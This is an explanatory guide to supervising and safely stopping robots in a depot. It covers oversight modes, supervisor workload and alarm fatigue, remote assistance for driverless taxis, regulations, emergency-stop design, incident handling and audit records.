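Staff can't tell by looking at a robot that it has been updated, so the depot puts a coloured tag on every updated robot and lists the tasks it hasn't yet repeated since the update. Operators check those tasks before they run, and the tag stays on until the robot's record since the update is long enough.

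## Supervising robots at work

Operators can check every task of a newly updated robot, but the depot can't spare enough people to do that for the whole fleet. Most of the time, a supervisor has to watch many robots at once or review the records later. The depot needs to decide which kind of supervision each task gets, and then find out whether the supervisors catch problems.

### Approving, watching and reviewing

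A robot can be made to wait for a person to approve each action, which is often called having a human in the loop. With a human on the loop, the robot acts by itself while a supervisor watches and can step in. A supervisor can also review the records afterwards and change a rule or setting to keep a mistake from happening again.

Requiring a supervisor to approve each plan can stop a bad one before the robot moves, but it also delays every good one. Watching the robot as it works avoids that delay, but the supervisor has to notice trouble in time to act. Reviewing the work afterwards can't prevent the first accident, but it can reveal patterns that nobody would see in a single task, such as a robot that drops boxes mostly from one rack.

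The right way to supervise a robot depends on how fast harm occurs, whether anyone can undo it, and whether the supervisor can see what matters. Suppose a supervisor watches by video as a robot drives at 1.5 metres a second. The picture takes a quarter of a second to arrive, the supervisor takes a second to react, and the stop command takes another quarter of a second to reach the robot. The robot travels 2.25 metres before it starts to brake and another 1.1 metres before it stops. Even an attentive supervisor could not stop it in time if a worker stepped out 80 centimetres ahead.

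| Event at the depot | How fast harm occurs | Can staff undo it? | What a supervisor can see | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robot meets a worker at the blind corner | Under a second | No | Nothing until the worker steps out | Automatic stop, with a review of near misses |
| An arm lifts a kind of container it has never handled | Seconds | Not if it breaks | The planned grip and the label | Approval before the lift |
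| A robot waits in a busy aisle | Minutes | Yes | Its position on the map | Watching, with power to move it |
| A robot puts ordinary boxes on the wrong bench | Hours | Yes | The order and the delivery record | Review afterwards |

A request for approval can easily leave out what the reviewer needs to judge it. A reviewer who sees only "grip box, drive to bench 3" can't tell that the box holds glass bottles of solvent. The depot therefore shows the original order, a photo of the load and its weight beside the plan. If nothing the depot could show would reveal the danger, asking for approval only delays the work and exposes the reviewer to blame for something they couldn't have seen.

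The same machine can work under different forms of oversight. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission while an operator supervises. According to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, the operator still had to make the final decision on each target. That requirement came at least partly from a choice about how to use the drone, and an organisation can reverse such a choice without changing the hardware. At the depot, turning off approval for a type of task counts as changing a safety setting, so it needs a second person's agreement.

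### How many robots one person can handle

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can keep working:

fan-out = (time a robot works unaided ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1

Suppose the depot's robots work for 10 minutes between interventions and each intervention takes 1 minute. The fan-out is 10 ÷ 1 + 1 = 11, because ten robots can work while the supervisor helps one. For 20 robots, the depot needs 20 ÷ 11, or about 1.8 supervisors, so at least two of the six operators on each shift would have to supervise.

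The formula assumes that no two robots need help at the same time. If a supervisor spends a minute helping one of ten robots while the other nine are working, and calls come at random, there is about a 59% chance that at least one of the nine calls during that minute. The table shows the effect of overlapping calls under a standard queueing model, in which calls arrive at random and the length of each intervention varies around an average of one minute.

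| Arrangement for 20 robots | Average wait before help starts | Robots stopped at any time, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Two supervisors with ten robots each | 1 minute 44 seconds | 4.3 |
| Two supervisors sharing all 20 | 1 minute 5 seconds | 3.5 |
| Three supervisors sharing all 20 | 11 seconds | 2.1 |

Sharing the fleet helps because whoever is free can take the next call. A third supervisor nearly eliminates the wait, but leaves only three operators to do everything else.

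Real calls also cluster more than they do in the model. If the wireless network fails for a moment and all 20 robots call for help when it returns, two supervisors need ten minutes to answer them all. The console sorts calls by urgency so that a robot blocking an aisle doesn't wait nine minutes behind one with a smudged label.

The intervention time has to include the time a supervisor takes to understand the scene. If that takes 30 seconds before the minute of help begins, the fan-out falls to 7.7 and the depot needs at least three supervisors.

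The calculated fan-out, or number of robots per supervisor, is much higher for more independent robots. With 60 minutes between one-minute interventions, it would be 61, but nobody can meaningfully watch that many robots. The formula works for robots that can detect when they need help, but a robot that doesn't detect that it is carrying the wrong box won't alert its supervisor.

### Attention and false alarms

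Someone has to look for trouble that the robots don't report, but people are bad at watching for rare events. In *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour.

People are more likely to miss things that appear rarely, even when they haven't been watching for long. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to find objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. At the depot, fewer than one task in a hundred is dangerous.

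A monitoring program doesn't get bored, so the depot could have one examine every task and send only the suspicious ones to a person. Suppose 4 of the 4,000 daily tasks are dangerous. The monitor catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

- True alarms: 4 × 0.95 = 3.8 a day
- False alarms: 3,996 × 0.02 = about 80 a day

Only about one in 22 of the monitor's alarms is real, even though its accuracy sounds impressive. A supervisor who dismissed every alarm would be right more than 95% of the time, so supervisors learn to dismiss alarms without reading them. The monitor also misses a dangerous task every five days, so a lack of alarms doesn't prove that the robots are working safely.

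The workload is manageable, since the 84 alarms a day come to 28 per shift, or 56 minutes at two minutes each. It matters more whether the supervisor still takes the twentieth alarm seriously.

The depot could make the monitor less sensitive. Suppose it then catches 80% of dangerous tasks and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. There would be 3.2 true alarms and 20 false ones a day, so about one alarm in seven would be real. Suppose also that supervisors recognise 60% of the real dangers when there are 80 false alarms a day, and 90% when there are 20. They would then stop 2.3 dangerous tasks a day with the sensitive setting and 2.9 with the less sensitive one. These recognition rates are invented. If supervisors did equally well in both cases, the sensitive setting would stop more dangerous tasks, so the depot has to measure how they respond before it picks a setting.

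It can also handle alarms according to their severity. An alarm about a possible injury pauses the robot until someone responds, while one about a crooked label goes on a list for the end of the shift. Because attention fades, supervisors swap places with floor operators every half hour, after telling them about any open alarms.

### What remote helpers do for driverless taxis

Driverless vehicles are a well-documented example of people supervising machines from a distance. The companies that operate them employ remote assistants, who respond when a vehicle can't proceed or when it is unclear how it should. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on replies from seven US companies, explains that these assistants generally don't steer, brake or accelerate. They might approve a manoeuvre or clarify a confusing scene, and the vehicle's software does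 the driving.

Tesla's assistants, however, can take control and drive at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, told the senator that some of its US staff could prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 miles an hour to get out of a traffic lane. It said they had never done this in on-road operations, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

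In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at a time for its 3,000 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, Not Control* (2026). That is about one for every 43 vehicles, but it doesn't show that a depot supervisor could handle 43 robots. Some of the cars would have been parked, and all seven companies questioned by a senator refused to say how often their assistants step in.

Waymo's own figures put an upper limit on how much human help its cars get. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock provide about 706,000 minutes a week, and the cars give more than 400,000 rides in that time. The assistants can therefore spend no more than about 1.8 minutes per ride on average, even if they are never idle. That could mean brief help on most rides or long interventions on a few, so the public still can't tell how independent the cars are.

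Waymo reported an average one-way delay of 150 milliseconds between its vehicles and assistants in the US, and 250 for assistants overseas, who make up half of the workforce. At Motional, information took 300 milliseconds to get from the vehicle to the assistant and 80 back. May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds one way. The senator's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but notes that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance.

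A car travelling at 30 miles an hour covers 6.7 metres during a round trip of half a second, before the assistant has had time to think. A stopped car can wait for help, so it is very important that the vehicle can recognise a problem early and stop somewhere safe. Several of the companies design their vehicles to do this, typically by pulling over, if they can't reach an assistant in time.

The companies also assured Senator Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. But federal crash investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. We can't estimate an error rate from one incident, and Markey is a critic of the industry who wants tighter rules. Still, the incident shows that a person and an automated system can fail together when each is supposed to catch the other's mistakes.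 Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the vehicle and assistant must be acceptably safe as a combination.

The depot takes the same approach with the vendor's remote staff. An engineer can answer a robot's question, such as which of two boxes matches the order, but the fleet server checks the resulting plan like any other. Remote staff may also lack local knowledge. Waymo, for example, requires its overseas assistants to hold a driving licence from their own country, not a US one. A vendor engineer abroad may know the robot well but not know that the depot is using a temporary fire exit, so the depot trains remote staff on its site rules before they can help.

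### What government rules ask of the human

Once its duties begin to apply, Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require providers to design high-risk AI systems that people can effectively oversee while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, spot unexpected behaviour, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to bring it to a safe state with a stop button or similar control. Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

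The US equivalent for weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It excludes unarmed platforms, so it wouldn't cover the depot's robots even if the depot belonged to the military. It calls for designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for operators to have training, clear feedback on the weapon's status, and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

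The directive doesn't require a person to approve every target. According to Just Security, the weapons it calls semi-autonomous, which engage only targets an operator has selected, roughly correspond to having a human in the loop. Operator-supervised weapons are closest to having a human on the loop, since they can select and engage targets while an operator watches and can end the engagement. Fully autonomous weapons can select and engage targets without further intervention, and the directive requires senior officials to review most of them before development and again before use. It doesn't define "appropriate levels", and the US government said in 2016 that it had left the phrase flexible on purpose because the right amount of judgment depends on the situation.

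The 2023 directive may soon change, so it is worth checking for a newer version before relying on it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) ordered an update within 90 days. The Pentagon was still revising the directive in late September, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian report based on The Washington Post.

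Other documents suggest that the Pentagon expects to move from having people approve AI's actions towards having people monitor them. Its revised targeting doctrine, approved in April, describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it, according to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

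Police robots are usually simpler to supervise, because an officer steers most of them remotely. In November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors approved a policy that would have let police use robots for deadly force if the chief or one of a few other senior commanders authorised it. A week later, after public protests, the board reversed its decision and prohibited the use of robots for deadly force. Under the policy, only assigned officers who have completed the required training may operate police robots.

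| | EU AI Act | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | San Francisco police policy (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Overseers have authority from their organisation and can reject the system's output | Commanders and operators exercise "appropriate" judgment; senior officials review most fully autonomous weapons | No one may authorise deadly force by a robot |
| Competence | Overseers understand the system's limits and the risk of over-reliance | The military certifies that operators have the necessary training | Only assigned, trained officers operate the robots |
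| Ability to intervene | A stop control or similar that leaves the system in a safe state | Clear ways to switch functions off; supervised weapons let the operator end an engagement before unacceptable damage | An officer controls the robot directly |

The EU wording is the most useful for a workplace because it covers what the overseer needs to understand as well as the controls they can use. San Francisco's is the easiest to check, since a ban leaves little room for interpretation. But neither the AI Act nor the directive sets a maximum number of machines per person, a minimum time for a decision or a share of errors that the person must catch. An organisation could put one trained supervisor with a stop button in charge of 60 robots and seem to have met most of the wording.

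Written requirements can also be waived. The US Department of Homeland Security requires human oversight of high-impact AI and forbids staff to rely only on AI output for an arrest or search. But a recent revision lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement of the policy, including these, if the exception is consistent with the law and government-wide rules, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. A buyer should check who can waive such a policy's requirements and whether that person has to record why.

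### Whether oversight is mostly nominal

Some security practitioners think much of this oversight is for show. In *The Authority Gap*, published in Security Management, aerospace threat manager Steve Tidwell calls relying on a human in the loop for fast AI agents a fallacy. He argues that a person can't audit reasoning at machine speed and ends up as a rubber stamp, which adds delay and a false sense of security. His example is a reviewer trying to spot a 0.05-millimetre deviation in a 10,000-line log.

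The article is an opinion piece without data, but other evidence supports part of it. People in the simulated combat experiment changed their judgements to match a robot that disagreed at random. The depot's numbers are further evidence, because an operator asked to approve 222 plans a shift, nearly all of them fine, would soon stop reading them.

The claim is too broad for robots, though. The depot's planner may write a plan in a second, but the robot takes about seven minutes to carry it out, and for many tasks a two-minute delay does no harm. Checking a result can also be much easier than checking how a machine arrived at it. A reviewer can see that a box of glass bottles is about to go under a heavy crate without following the planner's reasoning.

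Tidwell would also keep people involved. He would have them audit the limits on an agent instead of each transaction, and have the system prompt a supervisor to confirm unusual tasks. A new agent would start with a person approving every recommendation. The disagreement is therefore about where human attention is most useful, and he is probably right that having people approve everything wastes it.

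Oversight seems to work best when the machine can wait safely and the person gets a specific question and can see the answer without relying on the machine's own account. Remote assistance has these features when it goes well, but the evidence for it is weaker than it should be because the companies won't publish how often remote assistants intervene or make mistakes. Feedback also helps, as it did in the experiments with language-model assistants, because supervisors can't improve if they never find out which alarms were real.

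To test its reviewers, the depot plants 20 bad plans in the queue each month, and the fleet server blocks them from running even if someone approves them. If the reviewers catch only 8 of the 20, their approval is mostly a formality, and the depot should cut the number of alarms or find an automatic check for the dangers they miss. Catching all 20 would be encouraging, but reviewers who miss about 14% of bad plans could still do so by chance.

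Supervisors also need to be free to use their authority. If each of the 80 daily false alarms holds a robot for two minutes, the fleet loses 160 minutes of work, or about 22 tasks out of 4,000. The depot accepts that loss and leaves it out of supervisors' performance figures, because otherwise the quickest way to look efficient would be to approve everything.

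## Stopping a robot and handling an incident

Supervisors who are free to stop a robot also need a way to stop it without creating a new danger. If the power is cut, a robot arm may drop the box it is holding, and a legged robot may fall on someone standing next to it.

### Three ways to stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories according to what happens to the power. The US standard NFPA 79 also uses stop categories, as Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* explains. Universal Robots uses all three on its arms:

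| Category | What happens | Use on these arms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motors lose power immediately | A fault, or a breach of a safety limit |
| 1 | The motors bring the arm to a halt, then lose power | Emergency stop |
| 2 | The motors bring the arm to a halt and keep power to hold it there | Protective stop |

Most arms have spring-loaded brakes that close when the power goes off. In a category 0 stop, each joint brakes as fast as it can and the arm may leave its programmed path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on the path. If one of the depot's arms is reaching between two rack posts, a category 0 stop could make it hit a post.

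A controlled stop, however, depends on working motors and software. If either may be faulty, cutting the power immediately is usually safer, even if the arm hits the rack. A category 2 stop keeps a load steady and lets work resume quickly, but a fault could still move the arm because its motors have power.

### Protective stops and emergency stops

A safety function triggers a protective stop, and a person triggers an emergency stop. The stop category alone doesn't show which kind it is. Universal Robots lists category 2 for protective stops, but on ABB's IRC5 robot controller the inputs for both kinds trigger a category 0 or 1 stop, according to ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*.

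Emergency stops generally have to end with the power off. *Stop Categories*, an article on machine safety, explains that the main international standards and NFPA 79 limit emergency stops to categories 0 and 1, although a Canadian standard also permits category 2.

An emergency stop can't make up for missing sensors or guards. ManualsLib's *Robot stopping functions* calls it a "complementary protective measure", and Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function* gives the same warning for that company's arms. This is mostly because people take time to react and reach the button. If a robot is moving at 1.5 metres a second, and a packer takes one second to notice it and two more to reach a button, the robot travels 4.5 metres before it starts to brake.

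### Who may stop a robot and who may restart it

At the depot, anyone nearby can stop a robot without logging in, but only an identified, authorized person can restart it after an emergency stop.

Anyone should be able to stop a robot without logging in, because the first person to see a danger may be a cleaner or a visitor with no account. Even an operator would need about 20 seconds for a multi-factor login, and the robot could travel 30 metres in that time. If the stop was a mistake, usually only a few minutes of work are lost. Restarting needs more care because the robot can crush someone who has reached in to clear a jam. The person restarting it therefore has to know why it stopped, check that everyone is out of the way, and record their name with the decision.

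Some of this belongs in the machine's design. *Stop and Emergency Stop Function*, by the motor-drive maker Kollmorgen, lists these requirements: a stop must take priority over a start, category 0 and 1 stops must work in every operating mode, and resetting a stop must not create a hazard. So when someone pulls out the button on a depot robot, the robot stays still. An authorized person then resets the stop at the machine and gives a separate command to start.

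ISO 10218 has a similar safeguard for changing a robot's operating mode. The mode selector should lock in each position, for instance with a key, or the manufacturer can use an alternative such as access codes. The depot can use the same key or code for restarts.

Requiring a login after every protective stop would be excessive. If each of the 20 robots stopped 50 times a day for people walking past, staff would spend more than five and a half hours a day on 20-second logins. The robots therefore restart automatically once the person has moved away, unless the stop followed a collision or a fault. Doosan's arms also have a feature called Nudge, which lets someone resume work after a protective stop by pushing the arm, provided its tool is within a defined collaborative zone. This is convenient at a packing bench, but a push doesn't identify the person or show that they know why the arm stopped.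 The depot would turn Nudge off for any stop that needs an investigation.

Anyone can misuse an open stop. If someone presses a button as a joke and the restart takes ten minutes, the depot loses one or two tasks, or about 28 if the button stops the whole floor. The depot accepts these losses and doesn't penalise anyone who stops a robot in good faith, because a worker who fears blame may wait too long.

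Physical buttons also limit abuse, since anyone pressing one as a joke has to walk up to it in front of other people. If any device on the network could stop the robots, an intruder could remotely stop all 20 again after every restart, and the depot could lose all 4,000 of its daily tasks. INCIBE reported that an unauthenticated user of the internal Wi-Fi on Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 could reach the robot's emergency stop.

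The depot's fleet server therefore accepts stop commands only from consoles whose certificates it recognises. It doesn't check who is using them, so anyone in the control room can press stop. If one console keeps sending false stops, a supervisor can disconnect it, and the stop buttons on the robots still work.

A network command also passes through a console, a server and a radio link, any of which may fail. It shouldn't count as an emergency stop in the risk assessment unless the whole route meets the same safety requirements as a wired button.

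### Wireless stops and lost connections

A wired emergency stop button breaks a circuit, so a cut cable also stops the robot. A wireless button instead sends a short "all clear" message many times a second, and the robot stops if no message arrives within a set time, called the timeout.

Suppose a robot drives at 1.5 metres a second with a timeout of 0.5 seconds and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared:

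- Distance before braking: 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 metres
- Distance while braking: 1.5² ÷ (2 × 1.5) = 0.75 metres

The robot travels 1.5 metres before it stops. The depot's own robots, which brake at only 1 metre per second squared, would need almost 1.9 metres.

A shorter timeout reduces the distance but turns more brief radio gaps into needless stops. Suppose each of 20 robots loses its signal 1,000 times a day, and the gaps vary at random around an average of a tenth of a second. With the stronger brakes, the choice looks like this:

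| Timeout | Distance to rest | Needless stops a day, all 20 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 0.90 m | About 7,400 |
| 0.2 seconds | 1.05 m | About 2,700 |
| 0.5 seconds | 1.50 m | About 135 |
| 1 second | 2.25 m | About 1 |

The gap figures are invented, and a real site should measure its own, because gaps cluster behind metal racks and in crowded radio bands. Shortening the timeout cannot bring the stopping distance below 0.75 metres, since the robot still has to brake. Slowing the robot helps more. At 0.5 metres a second with a timeout of 0.5 seconds, it stops within about 33 centimetres. The depot would therefore slow its robots in busy aisles and improve the radio coverage before it shortened the timeout.

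The robot's own scanners don't rely on the radio link, so they can still trigger a protective stop when the connection fails.

The button keeps sending "pressed" until someone releases it, so that the robot can detect a press made while the connection was down. When the connection returns, the robot waits for an authorized restart if it receives "pressed", but can carry on with its task if it receives "all clear".

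People can also press the wrong button. With two identical handsets on a bench, a packer may stop robot 8 while robot 7 keeps coming. Each handset at the depot has a large number on it and a light that shows when it is connected. Every robot also has a wired stop button, in case the handset's battery is flat or someone has taken the handset to the other end of the building.

### When cutting the power makes a robot fall

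A wheeled robot usually stays upright without power, but a two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its joints to balance and can fall over if its motors lose power. The problem affects four-legged robots too. Boston Dynamics advises letting Spot sit down before switching off its motors.

If a rigid pole 1.7 metres tall, about the height of many humanoids, topples over, its top hits the floor at about 7 metres a second. A robot with loose joints would partly fold up and probably land more slowly, but tens of kilograms of metal could still badly injure someone. The danger area around a standing humanoid therefore extends at least as far as the robot is tall, even after someone presses the emergency stop.

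Alternatively, the robot could kneel or sit before it cuts the power, as in a category 1 stop, or stand still with the power on, as in category 2. Both depend on the balance software, which may be what failed. Sitting down also takes time and movement, which is a problem if the robot is pressing someone against a rack. The best response may vary with the fault, so a buyer should ask to see the robot stop while it is standing, walking, carrying a load and using stairs.

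ISO has not finished a standard for industrial robots that balance actively. When one was proposed, BSI, the British standards body, explained why existing standards left a gap. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes them, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, doesn't cover industrial sites.

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill that gap. By June 2026, ISO had begun consulting on a committee draft. Work started in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group. The standard would therefore be published around mid-2028 if there are no delays. DIN, the German standards body, also lists a planned European version, which it shows as a project that began in January 2026.

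The draft covers legged and other self-balancing robots in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it wouldn't cover a humanoid greeting visitors in a town hall. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction a person controls entirely, such as a humanoid that someone always steers remotely. A second part, on integrating the robots into a workplace, is due to follow. For now, a vendor can say it is following the draft but can't claim to meet a published standard, and the requirements may still change.

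### The Figure AI lawsuit

A California lawsuit concerns how the American humanoid maker Figure AI handled safety before any such standard existed. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued the company on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that it fired him days after he raised safety concerns.

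Gruendel claims he warned executives that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. According to the suit, impact tests on the F.02 model produced more than double the force needed to do so (Robotics and Automation News, 2025). The complaint also describes a malfunctioning robot that cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Robotics and Automation News gives the depth as three-quarters of an inch, but Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025) quotes the complaint's figure as a quarter of an inch, which is more likely to be right.

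Gruendel also alleges that Figure asked him to present a safety plan to two prospective investors, who went on to fund the company. He claims Figure then "gutted" the plan in the same month it closed the investment round.

Figure says that it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations are falsehoods it will discredit in court, according to Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* The suit was still pending in March 2026, according to AllMind's *Meet Figure AI*, a summary of a CNBC report.

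A verdict may not settle how dangerous the robots were, because a jury could decide why Figure fired Gruendel without deciding whether his technical claims were correct. The measured force is also little help in judging the risk in a particular workplace without knowing the robot's speed, which part struck the sensor, and how close people were allowed to get. Many large factory arms could break a skull, which is why they work behind fences. A buyer considering any humanoid should ask for its impact tests and for evidence that it detects people and stops in time.

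### From the accident to the restart

Suppose robot 7 at the depot drives too far towards bench 3 at 14:32 and traps a packer's leg. The depot takes these steps:

1. Make people safe. The nearest person presses the emergency stop and calls for first aid. A trained colleague then releases the robot's brakes by hand, and two people push it back. Nobody restarts the motors to free the packer.
2. Isolate the robot. A technician locks off the power to its motors and disconnects it from the network, but leaves its computer running if that is safe, because switching it off could erase evidence. If the fault may be in the fleet server, the supervisor stops the other 19 robots too.
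3. Keep the records. Staff photograph the scene and copy the logs from the robot, the fleet server and the planner before new entries overwrite them.
4. Revoke credentials. The depot suspends every login, certificate and token that someone could have used to command robot 7 or change its settings that day.
5. Find the cause. The investigators consider worn parts, a bad order, a misreading by the planner, a wrong setting and an intruder, and look for evidence against each.
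6. Test. They repeat the movement with a padded dummy in the packer's place, first with the fault present to confirm the cause, and then with the repair. They also check the other robots for the same fault.
7. Return to service. An authorized person who didn't make the repair approves the restart. The robot gets new credentials if anyone could have copied the old ones, and an operator watches its first tasks.

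If an intruder is still moving other robots, staff may have to change the order and cut off the intruder's access before copying the logs. Some laws set deadlines for reporting serious accidents, so one person starts the report straight away.

Locking off a robot's power protects anyone who then enters its work area. In 1979, Robert Williams, a worker at a Ford casting plant in Michigan, climbed into the storage racks to fetch parts by hand because the retrieval system was giving wrong inventory readings. The arm of one of the system's transfer vehicles struck and killed him. His is the first known case of a robot killing a person.

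The depot completes 600 fewer tasks when robot 7 is out of service for three days, and 667 fewer when the whole fleet stops for four hours. Managers may therefore want to skip the test with the dummy, especially if the explanation for the fault seems obvious, but if that explanation is wrong, robot 7 would return to work with the same fault.

### The hospital robots of 2022

Flaws found in a hospital robot system show why isolating one machine may not be enough. In April 2022, CISA published an advisory about the TUG, a wheeled robot from the American company Aethon that carries medicines, meals and linen. Researchers at the security company Cynerio had found five flaws in the server that directs the robots. One let anyone who could reach the server take control of the robots without logging in, and another let them add administrator accounts. Aethon fixed the flaws in version 24 of the software,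 and CISA knew of no public exploits for them.

If an intruder had commanded a robot to drive into a patient, the emergency stop would have stopped only that robot. The intruder could have kept commanding the others until the hospital disconnected the server. Porters would then have had to carry urgent medicines by hand, so the hospital would have needed a plan for that before the incident.

Changing the staff's passwords would not have removed an administrator account that the intruder had added. The hospital would have had to compare the server's accounts with a list kept elsewhere and delete any that nobody recognised. Since someone with administrator access might have altered the server's logs, the hospital would also have had to check them against records from the robots and the network. It would have been reasonable to reconnect the robots only after completing these steps and installing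 version 24.

### Records that trace an action to a person or an AI agent

A log entry that reads "robot 7 moved to bench 3" doesn't show whether a clerk, an operator or the planner caused the movement. The depot keeps these records for every task:

| Record | Contents | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The clerk's login, the exact text and the time | What a person asked for |
| Delegation | The token, its permitted action and its expiry time | What the planner had permission to do |
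| Planner | Its identity and model version, the text and images it received, and its plan | What the AI agent chose, and from what information |
| Checks | The rule checker's result and the name of any reviewer | How the plan got through |
| Control session | The person or program in command, the console, and the start and end times | Who could move the robot |
| Settings | Old and new values, and who changed and approved them | Whether the robot's limits or map had changed |
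| Movement | Commands to the motors, actual speed and position, and sensor readings | Whether the robot did what it was told |
| Stops | The trigger, the category and the name of the person who restarted the robot | Whether the safety functions worked |

All the clocks have to agree. If the robot's clock is two seconds behind the fleet server's, the movement log may show the robot moving before anyone told it to. A robot at full speed travels three metres in two seconds, so its logged position will be off by that much when matched against the commands.

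A robot that stores 20 detailed movement readings of four bytes each, 500 times a second, produces about 3.5 gigabytes a day, or 69 for the fleet. The depot keeps these readings for a week but permanently saves those from the minute before and after any emergency stop or collision. The other records are much smaller, so it can keep them for years. Each robot sends copies of its records to a separate server where programs can add entries but not change or delete them, because an intruder who controls a robot may also be able to edit its log.

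The records of the accident at bench 3 show that the clerk's order was correct and that the planner chose the right bench. No operator had command, and the motors followed the fleet server's instructions. But at 14:10, an integrator trying to correct a 15-centimetre error in the position of bench 3 on the map had entered the change in the wrong direction, which doubled the error to 30 centimetres. As a result, the robot drove 30 centimetres too far. Its scanner did not detect the packer's leg because it ignores a narrow strip in front of each bench, since otherwise the bench itself would trigger a stop.

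Without the settings record, the investigators might easily have blamed the planner. The depot restores the integrator's login and corrects the map. It also changes the procedure so that after anyone moves a bench on the map, a robot must approach it slowly with nobody nearby before the bench goes back into use.

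## Resolving conflicts between safety, security and ease of use

Under the depot's new procedure for moving a bench, the robot makes its first approach slowly, which holds up the bench for a few minutes. An integrator who is behind schedule may be tempted to skip this step. Many safety and security measures slow work down, and the person delayed is often not the person the measure protects.

### Security checks and stopping distance

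If a security check delays a stop signal, the robot travels further before it brakes. The formula for the separation distance shows how much this matters. It comes from ISO/TS 15066, and Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set it out as:

Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

The table applies it to a depot robot moving at 1.0 metre per second towards a person walking at 1.6 metres per second. The robot has a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. The values for C, Zd and Zr are invented.

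| Term | Meaning | Normal | With 50 ms more reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sh | Distance the person walks before the robot has stopped | 1.92 m | 2.00 m |
| Sr | Distance the robot travels before it starts to brake | 0.20 m | 0.25 m |
| Ss | Distance the robot travels while braking | 0.50 m | 0.50 m |
| C | Distance a body part can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
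| Zd | Possible error in the person's measured position | 0.08 m | 0.08 m |
| Zr | Possible error in the robot's position | 0.02 m | 0.02 m |
| Sp | Separation distance | 2.92 m | 3.05 m |

The extra 50 milliseconds add 0.13 metres to the required safety distance, because the person and the robot approach each other at a combined 2.6 metres a second. If the aisle has no room for that, the robot has to slow to about 0.95 metres a second, and the depot loses a little output. If nobody recalculates the distance, the person in the aisle is at greater risk of being hit.

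The robot's reaction time includes only delays between detecting a person and stopping the robot. Bricher and Müller (2025) explain in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* that this time must cover the worst case for every component in the safety function, including variations in communication delay.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a work cell where stopping the robot depends on several messages. When someone breaks the beams of a light curtain across the cell's open side, a signal goes to a safety controller outside the robot. The controller then sends a stop message by radio to software on the robot, which brings the robot to a halt.

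On the depot's mobile robots, the scanner, safety controller and brakes are wired together on board, so a safety stop doesn't depend on network messages, work orders, plans, token checks, map changes, video or logs. Checking these more slowly can delay the work, but it doesn't increase the separation distance.

That would change if the depot relied on a ceiling camera to stop its robots. The time to process the images, including any processing on a remote server, would then add to the delay before a robot stops, as *A Multisensory Edge-Cloud Platform for Opportunistic Radio Sensing in Cobot Environments* (2021) makes clear. The security checks may add very little delay. In *Converging Safety and Security* (2026), cryptography added an average of 0.36 milliseconds to messages on a wireless sensor link, which would increase the separation needed at these speeds by about a millimetre.

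A long delay can also stop the machine, because safety networks use timeouts like the one on the depot's wireless stop buttons. *Reliable Low Latency Wireless Communication Enabling Industrial Mobile Control and Safety Applications* (2018) gives typical limits of under 30 milliseconds. A security check that occasionally took 50 milliseconds would cause needless stops.

Encryption can also undermine the safety calculation. Under the black channel principle, described in *Testbed for Functional Safety-Relevant Wireless Communication Based on IO-Link Wireless and 5G* (2022), industrial safety protocols add their own counters, time limits and error checks to each message, so engineers don't have to validate the network underneath. But *On the Security of IO-Link Wireless Communication in the Safety Domain* (2022) warns that the usual error calculations may not hold once a security layer is in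 use. These calculations typically assume that individual bits flip at random, but decrypting a slightly damaged message can scramble a large part of it.

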